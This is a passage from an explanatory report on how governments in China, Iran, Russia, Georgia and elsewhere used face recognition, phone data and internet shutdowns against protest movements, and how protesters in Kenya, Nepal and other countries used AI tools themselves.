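The White Paper protests of November 2022 were the largest exception to the pattern of local grievances. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months, and many people believed that Covid barriers had trapped the victims, though officials denied it. Over the next few days, people held vigils and protests in Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities, and on many university campuses. Some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

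Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper. Everybody in the street understood what the protesters meant, but the police had no words to quote, as on the "slow-motion" day in Pinochet's Chile. People sent each other videos faster than the censors could delete them. Others sent them to Li, who runs the X account "Teacher Li is Not Your Teacher" and reposts footage of Chinese protests there, where the censors can't remove it.

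Surveillance did little to stop these protests from starting. As in Jiangyou, the police had no large organisation to infiltrate, because most of the vigils came together within a day or two. Software trained to spot known dissidents would not have helped the police much, since many participants had never protested before. The grievance was also unusually easy to share. Hundreds of millions of people had lived through lockdowns and knew that others had too, so they had less reason to wonder whether anyone else was angry. Kuran's model would predict a sudden change in that situation.

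Once the crowds went home, the police gained the advantage. By 28 November they had filled the streets with officers, and they stopped passers-by to search their phones for foreign apps. They also traced people who had worn masks, probably through phone records, since location data was already the favourite tool of the officers Chen and Zhan had interviewed that autumn.

The government dropped most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December. The protests may have hurried that decision, but officials had begun to relax the rules on 11 November, and infections were already spreading faster than they could contain them. Later that month, the police still detained people who had protested, including Cao Zhixin, a young editor at Peking University Press who had attended the Beijing vigil. They held her until April 2023.

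## What did AI and digital surveillance do in Iran?

When mass protests began in December 2025, Iran's government had owned face-recognition software for six years, had tied phone numbers to identity records and had tried to police women's dress remotely. The protests still reached all 31 provinces. Security forces shot thousands of people in the streets. Once the crowds had gone home, they tracked down protesters, as the Chinese police had after the White Paper protests. They arrested tens of thousands of people.

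Contracts and witness accounts document some of the ways Iran uses AI, and researchers have inferred others. For most arrests, nobody outside the security services knows whether the first lead came from software, a phone record or an informer.

### A secret purchase

In 2019 Iran's security services acquired FindFace, a face-recognition program made by the Russian company NtechLab. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026), an investigation for the journalism group Forbidden Stories, traced the sale through leaked company documents. NtechLab first authorised an Iranian start-up to install the software, and another Iranian company, Kama, later took over. Kama's head belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports directly to Iran's Supreme Leader and led the crackdown on the latest protests.

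One of the contracts, from November 2020, cost about 80,000 euros and covered searches of recorded video and photographs. The seller promised to handle "100 million faces" in under three seconds. Iran has about 90 million people, so the licence cost less than a tenth of a cent per person. Another contract, from 2021, cost about 180,000 euros and covered live identification from 200 cameras, or 900 euros a camera. Shanghai's Pudong district alone had more than a thousand times as many cameras. Two hundred cameras could cover some busy metro stations but not the whole country, although Iran may have signed other contracts that did not leak.

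An internal Kama document names the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence as users. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and the city of Mashhad also bought the software. It can list the people who appear alongside a chosen person, so officers can use one person's face to find their friends.

The purchase and the customers are well documented, but how officers used the software is not. In its brochure, NtechLab claims a "98% probability" of finding a face among 500 million. If that means 2% of the names are wrong, officers who used the software to name 50,000 marchers would accuse 1,000 people who had not been there.

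Three months before the leak became public, the digital rights group Holistic Resilience had reached a much less alarming conclusion. Its *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of “Surveillance and Interception” on Citizens* (2025) judged that full face recognition was still "technically out of reach" for Iran. It described a patchwork of Chinese cameras, trial algorithms and identity databases, much of it collecting data that no software yet analysed. According to *Iran’s Hybrid Surveillance Model*, from the group's PRISM surveillance project, the system's main strength is its links between phone tracking, national identity cards and public transport data.

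The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Holistic Resilience was assessing whether Iran had an integrated system that could identify protesters in the street, while the contracts cover stored footage and a small number of live cameras. The group may also not have known about a sale that the buyer and seller kept secret. Some agencies could probably identify people from clear images, but probably none could do so live across the country.

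### Policing the dress code

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her hijab, and the protests that followed became known as Woman, Life, Freedom. Security forces killed 551 protesters and arrested about 20,000 people, according to UN figures cited in *The Islamic Republic’s War on Iranians*.

The Stimson Center, a US think tank, reports that the authorities used security-camera footage to identify demonstrators, though this need not have involved AI. A bank's camera filmed a man named Mansur handing out leaflets for the movement, and security forces obtained the recording. Mansur told Abdelilah and Métézeau that they then went to his 13-year-old daughter Hasti's school to arrest her. She was seriously injured as they pursued her. Software may have matched his face in the recording, or someone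 who knew the family may have recognised him.

After Amini's death discredited the street patrols, the authorities turned to methods that did not require officers to confront women in public. Women in several provinces began receiving text messages warning that they had broken the dress code. Officials said city cameras linked to identity records made this possible. In 2022 the government also announced that it would use face recognition in public places.

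To send such a text, a person or a machine has to notice an uncovered head, identify the woman and look up her phone number. Only the first two steps could use AI. Holistic Resilience found that Iran's algorithms were poor at telling whether a woman was veiled, so people did much of the noticing. Camera operators did some of it, and members of the public send in reports through the Nazer phone app. Phone records, identity cards and number plates can then reveal the woman's name. The texts are well documented, but it is not known how many began with face recognition.

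Nobody has published a reliable count of the women who go out uncovered, so the effect of all this on behaviour is hard to measure. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. Officials said they had issued more than 97,500 public warnings over the 2025 New Year holiday, or roughly 7,000 a day if the count covers two weeks. In October 2025 a Tehran official announced that 80,000 trained volunteers would monitor women's dress. If each volunteer gave two hours a week, their total hours would equal those of 4,000 full-time officers.

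Between June and October 2025 the authorities also closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses for serving women without the hijab. In August 2026 they announced a new "moral security" court in Tehran as the morality police returned to the streets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. The government would have had little need for the volunteers or the patrols if its cameras had made women comply.

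### Protests in every province

On 28 December 2025 merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops in protest at rising prices and the collapse of the currency. The Institute for the Study of War and the Critical Threats Project, two US research groups, counted 31 protests on 31 December, 56 on 1 January and 70 on 2 January. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), which includes these counts, describes the wave of protests as the largest since the 1979 revolution. The protests reached about 200 towns and cities.

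Early in the protests, some people received a text telling them that the state had noted their "presence at illegal gatherings" and had them under "intelligence monitoring". Researchers later inferred that the government had most likely found them through phone location data, according to *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters*, a New York Times article published in The Irish Times. This method would not require AI.

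The messages may have frightened some people into staying at home, but the crowds kept growing for more than a week. One likely reason is that, as with China's lockdowns, no organiser had to spread the grievance, because every Iranian could see the exchange rate and the price of food. The police therefore had few secret preparations to detect. Another is that many of the early protests were in small and medium-sized towns, which probably have fewer cameras than Tehran.

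The punishment protesters could expect was also unclear. President Masoud Pezeshkian wrote on 29 December that the government should listen to the protesters. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said on 3 January that protest was justified but that "rioters" should "be put in their place". By then security forces had already killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders in eight provinces, according to a human rights organisation that the UN mission considers credible. On 2 January several funerals for the dead turned into protests, a kind of backlash that surveillance alone seldom produces.

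### Shutdown and massacre

On the evening of 8 January, as the protests peaked, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The violence escalated soon afterwards. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in Tehran, Karaj and Fardis told the UN Human Rights Council's investigators that security forces had fired on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. One Tehran hospital reportedly received more than 200 injured people in an hour.

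The protests had filled streets in every province, but by 11 January they were much smaller, and observers recorded only one between 14 and 28 January. The observers were counting during a blackout and may have missed others, but the movement had still almost disappeared within a week.

The effects of the shutdown and the shooting are difficult to separate because the two began within hours of each other. But huge crowds were on the streets on 8 and 9 January, after the shutdown began, so cutting communications did not clear them. The shutdown did keep people from learning what was happening in other cities, and it hid the killing from the outside world. The combination of shutdown and shooting also fits Gohdes's finding that areas of Syria with little internet access had more indiscriminate violence.

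AI's role during those days is mostly unknown. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, told Abdelilah and Métézeau that he assumed FindFace was running, because the regime needed every resource it had, but he could not verify it. Even if it was, gunmen firing into a crowd do not need to identify anyone. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, relaying a CNN report, describes surveillance drones as part of the crackdown. It is not clear whether Iran used software to interpret the footage, and a commander can see where a crowd is heading without it.

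NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, said the lack of real information was helping to spread fake AI-generated material and pro-regime accounts. It is unclear who made the fakes, or whether many people inside Iran could see them while offline.

### How many people died?

The death toll is disputed, and the highest figure is about ten times the lowest.

| Who gives the figure | When | Deaths |
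|---|---|---|
| Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans | 21 January 2026 | 3,117, including security forces |
| HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency | 28 January 2026 | 6,221 confirmed, with 17,091 more under investigation |
| A rights organisation that the UN mission calls credible | By March 2026 | More than 7,000 |
| Estimates in the UK government's bulletin | Mid-January 2026 | About 12,000 to 20,000 |
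| Early estimates cited by Abdelilah and Métézeau | March 2026 | More than 30,000 |

HRANA's confirmed figure is best treated as a minimum. Its total would have passed 23,000 if every case it was investigating had proved genuine, but some may have been duplicates or mistakes. The UN mission could not enter Iran and said it could not give a precise estimate.

The sides also disagree about who the dead were. The Iranian government classed only 690 of them as "rioters". A slightly later HRANA count of 6,373 deaths, published by Kayhan Life, included 5,993 protesters and 214 members of the security forces. According to one witness, security forces made families say falsely that their dead relatives had belonged to the Basij, the Revolutionary Guards' volunteer militia. If so, any count that relied on what families said would have listed some protesters as members of the security forces.

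### What the shutdown cost

The government has not published the cost of the blackout, but it began looking for exceptions almost at once, which suggests that the cost was high. After several days it restored a domestic network that gave access to Iranian websites. On 17 January overall connectivity was still about 2 per cent of its usual level. Late in January, some business permit holders could reportedly use the internet at chambers of commerce for about 20 minutes a day, under supervision.

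If a tenth of the economy stops when the internet does, a 19-day shutdown costs about half a per cent of a year's output, or about 1.5 billion dollars in an economy producing 300 billion a year. These figures are invented, but any plausible estimate is thousands of times the price of the FindFace contracts. A shutdown also hurts merchants who have not protested, and Iran's merchants had just started an uprising over money.

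The state also loses intelligence when it cuts internet access, as Gohdes argues about Syria, though phone companies may still have logged where phones were, depending on how they cut the service. The domestic network reduces both losses by keeping banks and shops working and moving people onto services that the state can monitor more easily. Global apps such as WhatsApp, Instagram and Telegram were already banned before the protests.

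A small minority of Iranians got round the blackout with Starlink, a satellite internet service that the state has outlawed. The government jammed the signal and confiscated terminals. Under a law passed in October 2025, users can face the death penalty if a court finds them to be "enemy agents". Others briefly picked up networks from neighbouring countries, or passed on news by telephone once outgoing international calls resumed on 13 January. One person travelled about 600 miles to upload a video.

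These methods mostly carried evidence out of the country. They were much less useful for planning a march, which requires reaching thousands of people at once. A chatbot running on a foreign company's computers would also have been out of reach. Organisers had to be careful with the workarounds too, because researchers have found spyware in apps that posed as VPNs and Starlink services.

### Finding people afterwards

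Arrests began during the protests and continued long after them. HRANA counted 42,324 by 28 January, and the organisation cited by the UN mission estimated more than 50,000 by mid-February. That is more than double the figure for the 2022 protests. On 17 February the judiciary said it had referred 10,538 people for prosecution.

Much of this work was conventional. A resident of north-western Iran told Reuters that plainclothes officers had searched the family's home, arrested a brother and a cousin, and taken every phone and laptop (via Al-Monitor, 2026). Officers can search a seized phone for contacts, photographs of a march and the names of people in a group chat. Security forces also arrested medical staff who had treated injured protesters.

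The authorities could use phone networks to find people from a distance and disrupt their connections, neither of which requires machine learning. Iranians must register their phones and SIM cards to use the national mobile networks, so a record of which phones were near a protest is nearly a list of names. A system called Siam lets the authorities track a user's movements and slow the data connection on a chosen phone.

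The best evidence that Iran used AI comes from people whom the security forces questioned. They and a government security official told The New York Times that interrogators had relied on face recognition and phone data, in sessions that sometimes lasted many hours. The official said the aim was to find the "leaders of the riots". The use of face recognition is therefore much better documented after the protests than during them, but this testimony does not show how many of the 50,000 arrests it led to. The Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence could already buy FindFace before the 2022 protests, so the purchase alone cannot explain why arrests more than doubled.

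The software may have mattered most because it let officers identify protesters after a protest had ended. Officers can collect videos from cameras and social media during a protest and search them later, which is what the 2020 licence covered. Mahdi Saremifar of Holistic Resilience told The New York Times that the government ends up with a long list of names and can visit each person "maybe a month later or two months later". Protesters who got home safely on 8 January therefore could not know whether they were on the list.

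Some people were on the list by mistake, and Iranians described being wrongly identified by face recognition or location data. Location data will also flag a shopkeeper whose shop faces the square. The authorities already had tens of thousands of people in custody and do not seem to have regarded such mistakes as a reason to stop.

The state also punished people without jailing them. It suspended the SIM cards of some people who had posted about the protests, while others received warning calls or lost access to banking services. The UN mission documented similar cases from June 2025, after Israel's strikes on Iran. Journalists and activists whose SIM cards the state had disabled also lost access to banking and education, with no court order or charge. Some had to delete posts or publish praise for the government to get their SIM cards back. Like the red health codes in Henan, these methods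 make punishment easier without any AI.

### The hunt abroad

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign, which killed Khamenei. The government survived and kept searching for protesters through the war. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) draws on interviews with more than 75 people, including lawyers, human rights experts and ordinary Iranians, and describes the fiercest repression in decades.

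In the cases the investigation describes, much of the hunt depended on officers and families. Pouriya, a 21-year-old engineering student, had already spent days in jail for filming protests when investigators summoned him in March and accused him of helping to kill a local official. In north-eastern Iran, security forces dragged 15-year-old Abbas Nio Bajizahi out of bed. He next appeared blindfolded in a video of a forced confession.

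After Zahra, a 23-year-old student in Turkey, supported the protesters on Instagram, intelligence officers threatened to arrest her mother and then visited the family home many times to pass on messages to her. The officers needed no advanced technology to identify or frighten her, because her posts were public and they could reach her relatives. *Como o Irã persegue manifestantes no exterior* (Galão, 2026) reports that the government has also cancelled the passports of protesters abroad.

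In September 2026 Iranian media promoted a website called Elaaj, which publishes personal details of Iranians living abroad, sometimes including their photographs, jobs and places of residence. *Überwachungsprojekt nimmt Iraner:innen im Ausland ins Visier* (Khalifa, 2026) reports that the site holds about 1,600 profiles and that, by its own account, about 600 came from public tips. Supporters of the regime can send information through the website or a messaging app, according to *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad* (The National, 2026).

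The source of the other 1,000 profiles is unknown. An LLM agent could have compiled many of them from public posts for a few dollars each, judging by experiments by Lermen and colleagues, but a small team of clerks could have compiled them too. Elaaj has not disclosed who runs it.

### Does fear now keep people at home?

Many Iranians told Reuters that the repression was working and that people who might have protested were "paralysed with fear". In RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'*, others described a worse climate of fear than before the war. State media broadcast confessions and news of executions. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s execution drive intensifies as war provides cover for repression* (2026) reports that Iran had recently executed more protesters.

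These accounts are credible, but we cannot tell from them how much of the fear comes from surveillance. The killings in January might be enough to explain it. The UN mission wrote that millions of people took to the streets. If two million did, and security forces killed 6,500 protesters and arrested 50,000 people, a protester had roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of being killed and a 2.5 per cent chance of being arrested. The imaginary citizen in the earlier example stayed at home once the risk of jail passed 0.5 per cent. Reuters estimated only tens of thousands of protesters, which would make the risks many times higher.

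Surveillance can make that fear last, because officers can still search the footage from January. The government can exploit the fear without identifying anyone. On 1 March, the day after the bombing began and the US president urged Iranians to take over their government, the Revolutionary Guards texted the public that they would treat any action that disrupted security as cooperation with the enemy. A mass text requires no AI, and people who already believed that the state could find them had good reason to take the warning seriously. The bombing and another internet shutdown also gave them reasons to stay indoors.

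### The neighbourhood platform

In late November 2026, amid new signs of unrest, the government launched a national system it describes as AI-powered. According to The Algemeiner's *Iran's New AI Surveillance Network Raises Fears of Crackdown* (2026), which relies on Iranian state media for the details, the system maps each neighbourhood's resources, identifies influential local people and coordinates social services through mosques and the Basij.

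The government presents the platform as a way to run services locally, and although people fear it will be used for surveillance, no such use has been documented so far. The fear has a clear basis, because the Basij helped to suppress the January protests, and a list of the people whom neighbours listen to would help anybody trying to stop a protest from spreading. The government could also use the list to decide whom to win over. In China, Xu found that counties with better surveillance spent more on security and less on welfare. Iran's platform could combine surveillance with welfare, because a family that asks the local Basij for help also gives the Basij information about itself.

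The AI may be the least important part of the platform. Volunteers who know their streets could draw up much the same list by hand, and their grudges and mistakes would affect the results of any software that relies on their reports. By early December the platform had been running for less than two weeks, too short to show whether officials were using it to deliver food parcels, find opponents or both.

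## What happened in other protest movements?

China and Iran both had strong security forces and far more AI than their opponents. Elsewhere the state was weaker, or protesters used AI themselves, and some of those movements won at least part of what they wanted.

### Russia: a cardboard man on the metro

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for repeatedly breaking the rules on protests. Russians who protest alone do not have to notify the authorities unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". A court later decided that the cardboard figure counted as such an object because it had a prop.

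According to police reports cited in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), an anti-extremism unit had found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel by 24 August and had his name and address by 26 August. On 30 August officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later they arrested him at a metro station. He said they told him that the metro's face-recognition cameras had spotted him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros.

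If Glukhin was right, the software matched a Telegram photograph of him to a stored one, which would have saved detectives time. It would also have found him on the metro by checking for his face at many stations at once, a job that would otherwise have taken an impractical number of officers.

The judges inferred that the police had used face recognition, although no police report mentioned it and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. The pictures contained nothing that named Glukhin, yet the police identified him in less than two days. When the judges asked the Russian government whether officers had used the technology, it did not answer, and it defended their actions by citing a decree on metro cameras that can identify "target persons". An acquaintance could have given the police his name, but the government never suggested that.

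Glukhin's case was part of a wider shift toward detaining people after protests. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project whose findings the judges cited, counted 219 such cases in 2018, usually involving one or two people per event. Police began doing this widely in 2020, the year Moscow finished adding live face recognition to all of its roughly 175,000 cameras. They took people from workplaces and university classes, and one person from a school lesson. The paperwork typically recorded only that an officer had "identified" somebody, so OVD-Info also had to infer that police had used face recognition.

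Delay also helps the police. They have a year to bring the most common protest charge, and have brought some charges more than six months after the event. Repeated offences can bring a prison sentence, and OVD-Info argues that officers can time old cases to build a record of repeat offending. A protester who thinks she has committed one minor offence may not know that the police have footage of four.

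In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him 9,800 euros plus costs. Russia had left the European human rights convention the previous September, so the ruling matters more for countries that are still members. It does not ban them from using police face recognition. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, explains that the court objected to police using the technology on protesters without detailed rules and safeguards against abuse.

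### When cameras help a foreign enemy

In 2026 Russia's security services switched off parts of the surveillance system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, according to a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic (Srivastava and Miller, 2026). Engineers checked the system, tried to isolate it from the internet and turned it back on. It is separate from the roughly 300,000 cameras that watch Muscovites, including protesters.

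The officials were reacting to the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader that February. Israeli intelligence had collected huge amounts of footage from Tehran's traffic cameras and used AI, along with human sources, to work out when and where he would meet his aides. Older video software offered a few dozen preset searches, such as for a vehicle type or number plate. Newer systems can search millions of hours of footage for anything described in writing, such as two men handing over a bag.

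Anonymous sources described the shutdown, but the head of Russia's Federal Security Service, Alexander Bortnikov, publicly confirmed the fear behind it. He called the killings in Iran a warning and said that software flaws in Tehran's cameras had helped locate the victims. A camera network therefore creates a security risk for the government that runs it, and the risk grows as the software for searching footage improves.

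Dissidents are unlikely to benefit much from hacked cameras. A Ukrainian hacker told Srivastava and Miller that people still regularly break into Moscow's cameras, but searching a city's footage takes resources that few protest groups have. Even Iran's hackers, who got into cameras in Israel, gained little because they could not analyse the constant flow of images.

### Hong Kong and Belarus: naming the police

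Protesters have also tried to identify the police. During Hong Kong's 2019 protests against a bill allowing extradition to mainland China, officers stopped displaying identification numbers and protesters hid their own faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe umbrellas, masks and laser pointers as low-tech ways to interfere with cameras. The public does not know how extensively the police used face recognition during the protests.

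One protester, Colin Cheung, built a program to match photographs of officers with pictures collected online, The New York Times reported that July. In Belarus, riot police wore balaclavas during the huge protests against President Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election in 2020. Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian technologist living in the United States, published a video of software that he said could identify officers from the uncovered part of their faces. Both projects were technical demonstrations by individuals, and there is little sign that either movement used them widely.

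Facial recognition is in one respect easier for activists identifying police than for the state identifying citizens, because there are far fewer officers than citizens. Hong Kong has roughly 30,000 police officers and 7.5 million residents. If a program wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000, searching for a face among all the officers produces about one wrong match every three searches, while searching among all the residents produces about 75 wrong matches each time.

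Activists have no official photo archive, so they have to find pictures of officers on social media or in old news reports. If the right officer's picture is missing, any match the face recognition program returns will be the wrong person, and publishing that name may expose an innocent person and their family to attack.

This contest did not decide the outcome of either movement. Hong Kong's government withdrew the extradition bill in autumn 2019 and banned masks at protests. Street protests had already shrunk during the pandemic when Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020, with sentences of up to life in prison. In Belarus, Lukashenko stayed in power after mass arrests.

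### Kenya: a chatbot and a tax bill

Kenya has competitive elections, an active press and one of Africa's largest communities of software developers. In June 2024 its government proposed tax rises worth 346 billion shillings (2.67 billion dollars). On 13 June the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi released Finance Bill GPT, a version of ChatGPT. He had given it the text of the bill and, according to Citizen Digital, some articles by journalists. Users could ask it how a clause would affect fuel prices, and it also gave them lawmakers' phone numbers. Another chatbot covered what politicians had said in parliamentary debates.

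Nation's *When AI helped Gen Z take down the government* credits Finance Bill GPT with starting a digital revolution and forcing politicians to retreat. That claim is hard to support without knowing how many people used the tool. Protesters had several other ways to learn about the bill, including volunteers' TikTok videos explaining it in local languages and sign language. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) describes a movement that began on TikTok and X and kept using them to coordinate.

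Global Voices reports an analysis of 25 million posts about the protests, which found that about 700,000 (2.8 per cent) were original and almost 90 per cent were reposts. Volunteers had organised "retweet chains" to push hashtags up the national rankings. A chatbot can reduce the work of writing the original posts, but the campaign seems to have depended mostly on people's willingness to repost them.

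Ordinary tools did most of the other work too.

- Organisers circulated lawmakers' mobile numbers on social media. So many calls and texts arrived that some phone batteries ran down in under 15 minutes.
- Protesters used Zello, an app that turns phones into walkie-talkies, to warn each other about police and tear gas. Its low-quality audio still worked when mobile data speeds in three cities fell by nearly 40 per cent on 25 June, a day after the regulator had promised not to restrict access.
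- One online appeal raised 29.8 million shillings from more than 34,000 people, about 880 shillings (7 dollars) each, as protesters collected money for medical bills and funerals.

On 25 June protesters broke into parliament, and President William Ruto abandoned the finance bill the next day. By early July at least 39 people had died. Many protesters were by then demanding that Ruto resign, but he did not, and parliament passed another finance bill a year later.

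The Kenyan state's response relied on force and phone records. Amnesty International's *This Fear, Everyone Is Feeling It* (2025) reports at least 3,000 arrests, 83 enforced disappearances and 128 deaths for the protests of 2024 and 2025. Amnesty found that security agencies traced people using call records and location data from phone masts, according to Etyang's *Tech-facilitated violence increased during Gen Z protests* (2025). Amnesty also accused the authorities of paying trolls to threaten organisers. The interior minister replied that the government did not sanction harassment, according to the BBC's *Kenyan authorities paid trolls to threaten Gen Z protesters, Amnesty says*.

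Government supporters used AI for propaganda, but the bill still failed. Global Voices describes faked pictures of protesters with foreign flags and face-swapped videos meant to discredit opposition leaders. Paid or suspicious accounts also posted identical messages and AI-generated images within minutes of each other to promote rival hashtags.

AI made some forms of dissent easier without making them safer. Abductors seized and tortured the student Billy Mwangi after he posted an AI-generated satirical picture of Ruto. Venezuelan journalists used AI-generated newsreaders to hide their identities, but Mwangi had no such protection because he posted the picture himself. In 2025 the authorities charged the software engineer Rose Njeri under a cybercrime law for building a tool, possibly without AI, that emailed objections to parliament's finance committee.

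### Nepal: an interim leader chosen on Discord

In September 2025, Nepal's government set off protests by banning social media platforms in a country already angry about corruption and unemployment. Like China's lockdowns, the ban gave millions of people the same grievance at once. Police killed 19 people on 8 September. The next day, crowds burned government buildings and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

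IANS's *Nepal* (2026) puts the death toll over the two days at 77. Earlier counts by other outlets were slightly lower. The killings on the first day seem to have brought more people out to protest, as killings had in Iran, but Nepal's leaders had much less power to keep killing. Nepal had gone through 27 prime ministers since 1990, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

The protesters had no leader who could negotiate, and the army asked them to nominate someone. They debated the choice on a Nepali non-governmental organisation's server on Discord, a chat app popular with gamers. Nieman Reports' *Nepal’s Discord Revolution and the Press* describes young moderators struggling to keep order while speakers argued about whom to send to the army. The participants chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice known for fighting corruption. On 12 September the president swore her in as interim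 prime minister, though the constitution gave him no clear way to do so.

Few people voted. Crypto News Navigator's *Discord becomes polling booth* reports 7,713 votes on a server with more than 145,000 members, but it is an aggregator's report and therefore weak evidence. Moderators closed the poll when Karki passed 50 per cent, so about 3,900 people chose the nominee for a country of roughly 30 million. Some young Nepalis thought the vote was flawed. It was a poor substitute for an election, but it gave the army and president somebody to deal with. Unlike the movements Tufekci describes, this one made an important decision within days.

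AI had a small part in the choice. ChatGPT compared the strengths and weaknesses of possible leaders and recommended Karki for the transition and Balen Shah, a rapper who was then mayor of Kathmandu, for the longer term. The Morning Telegraph reports that these suggestions spread quickly through Discord servers, livestreams and encrypted chats. Because the advice seemed independent of any faction, it could have helped strangers agree on a candidate. But Karki's record and her distance from the parties were reason enough to pick her, and there is no evidence of how many voters had seen the chatbot's answer or cared about it.

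Nepal then held a general election on 5 March 2026. More than 800,000 new voters had registered, over two-thirds of them from Generation Z, according to Chatham House's *Nepal's general election will test the political power of Gen Z* (2026). The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded only in 2022, won nearly two-thirds of the seats, and Shah became prime minister. By July young people were protesting again, against his government's evictions and crackdown on dissent, according to Mirza's *Nepal's Renewed Gen-Z Reckoning* (2026). In September people injured in the uprising told The Kathmandu Post that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised (*Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics*, 2026).

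### Georgia: fines that arrive months later

Georgia is the clearest case of a government using identification to wear down a large movement. In November 2024 the ruling party, Georgian Dream, suspended talks on joining the European Union, and mass protests followed. Police beat protesters and used water cannon and rubber bullets. Georgia's public defender recorded 282 cases of physical abuse. The protests continued and spread to 37 of the country's 55 cities.

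Fines for blocking a road could arrive months after a protest. *Seen and Silenced*, a June 2026 AlgorithmWatch investigation by George Beridze, describes the case of a lecturer given the pseudonym Nino. In March 2025 a court summoned her over a protest two and a half months earlier. Camera footage showed her trying to cross a road, and the court fined her 5,000 lari (about 1,850 dollars), more than two months' average income. The authorities later froze her bank accounts.

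The interior ministry has bought a face-recognition system called Polyface from Papillon, a Moscow company, since 2013. It can search civil registry photographs. Beridze compared footage from the cameras with the purchase documents and identified three probable uses:

1. A camera moves from face to face without an operator, pausing on each long enough to capture it.
2. An officer points the camera at someone and searches for that face while the protest is going on.
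3. The software raises an alert when it sees anybody on a list prepared in advance.

The evidence that police used face recognition for the fines is good but indirect. A lawyer, Nika Simonishvili, heard a prosecutor say in court "We use Artificial Intelligence" before the prosecutor's colleague hurriedly silenced her. InterPressNews' *GYLA* quotes the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association as saying that pictures from face-recognition cameras are typically the only evidence in these cases. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2025) uses the more cautious phrase "reported use". Once police have fined someone several times, officers may recognise them without software.

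By 18 March 2025 the fines came to 2 million lari, or only 400 fines at 5,000 lari each. If 50,000 different people had protested by then, fewer than one in 100 had been fined. But the risk accumulated for people who came every night. If the chance of a fine is 1 per cent each evening, someone who attends 100 evenings has a 63 per cent chance of at least one fine, while someone who attends 15 Saturday marches has a 14 per cent chance. Nino stopped going to the daily protests but still attends the big Saturday ones.

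The heaviest penalties fell on people who protested regularly. By December 2025, courts had fined a teacher, Gota Chanturia, 365,000 lari for allegedly blocking a road 73 times. Recognition software makes this kind of targeted repression easier because it can find the same person in recordings from many different evenings.

Protesters at first shared the cost through donation funds that paid people's fines. If 10,000 supporters gave 200 lari each, they could cover all 2 million lari. A researcher called Elene said a fine felt almost like a badge of honour at that time. The government then seized the funds' accounts, and protesters had to borrow or ask friends for money. Nino thought far fewer people came to protest afterwards. The seizure didn't involve AI, but it made every identification more frightening.

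AlgorithmWatch concludes that cameras and fines broke the movement when violence could not. The people Beridze interviewed describe giving up for that reason, but he interviewed only a few and gives no regular crowd counts. Other pressures increased over the same months. In February 2025 parliament raised the maximum detention for minor protest offences from 15 to 60 days, and in October it made repeated offences punishable by up to two years in prison. Most movements also shrink after their peak, as Cantoni and Kao found, though Georgia's has lasted much longer than most.

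The government has not changed course or ended the protests. Thousands marched in Tbilisi on 28 November 2026, two years after the protests began (De Bartolo 2026, *Tbilisi, a due anni dalle prime proteste*). A few days later, Caucasian Knot reported the 734th consecutive day of protest (*Проевропейские акции в Тбилиси продолжаются 734 дня подряд*).

### Should protesters be allowed to wear masks?

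Georgia's protesters responded to the cameras by covering their faces. Cornet's *In Tbilisi* describes costume masks, wide hats, lace and sunglasses. Parliament had already raised the fine for wearing a mask at a protest to 5,000 lari in December 2024, the same as for blocking a road. A masked protester might still be safer, because police usually had to catch her on the spot, whereas a camera could identify an uncovered face weeks later. In October 2025 repeated mask-wearing became a crime, which made covering up much more dangerous.

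Masks also had drawbacks for the movement. Nino said she could no longer pick out friends, and the crowd made her anxious. In the joining condition, a mask lowers the probability of punishment, *p*, but it can also reduce the social reward, *S*, because friends cannot see who came. A mask does not guarantee anonymity either, since Polyface's maker says the software can recognise partly covered faces.

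Democracies are also debating restrictions on masks. In 2025 the British government proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity in areas police designate because of a protest. Nassau County, outside New York City, banned most face coverings in public in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion. Supporters argue that masks frighten bystanders and let violent people escape punishment. Opponents reply that peaceful people have good reasons to hide their faces, including exiles whose relatives live under the governments they are protesting against.

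The strength of each argument depends on what police may do with their footage. A mask ban does little harm to peaceful marchers if police may search only for people suspected of violence, but it removes their main protection if police may identify everyone in the crowd. In 2020 the UN human rights chief recommended that states never use face recognition to identify peaceful protesters, and observed that crowds had traditionally given people some protection from being singled out. A country could adopt both that rule and a mask ban, though marchers would have to trust the police to obey the rule.

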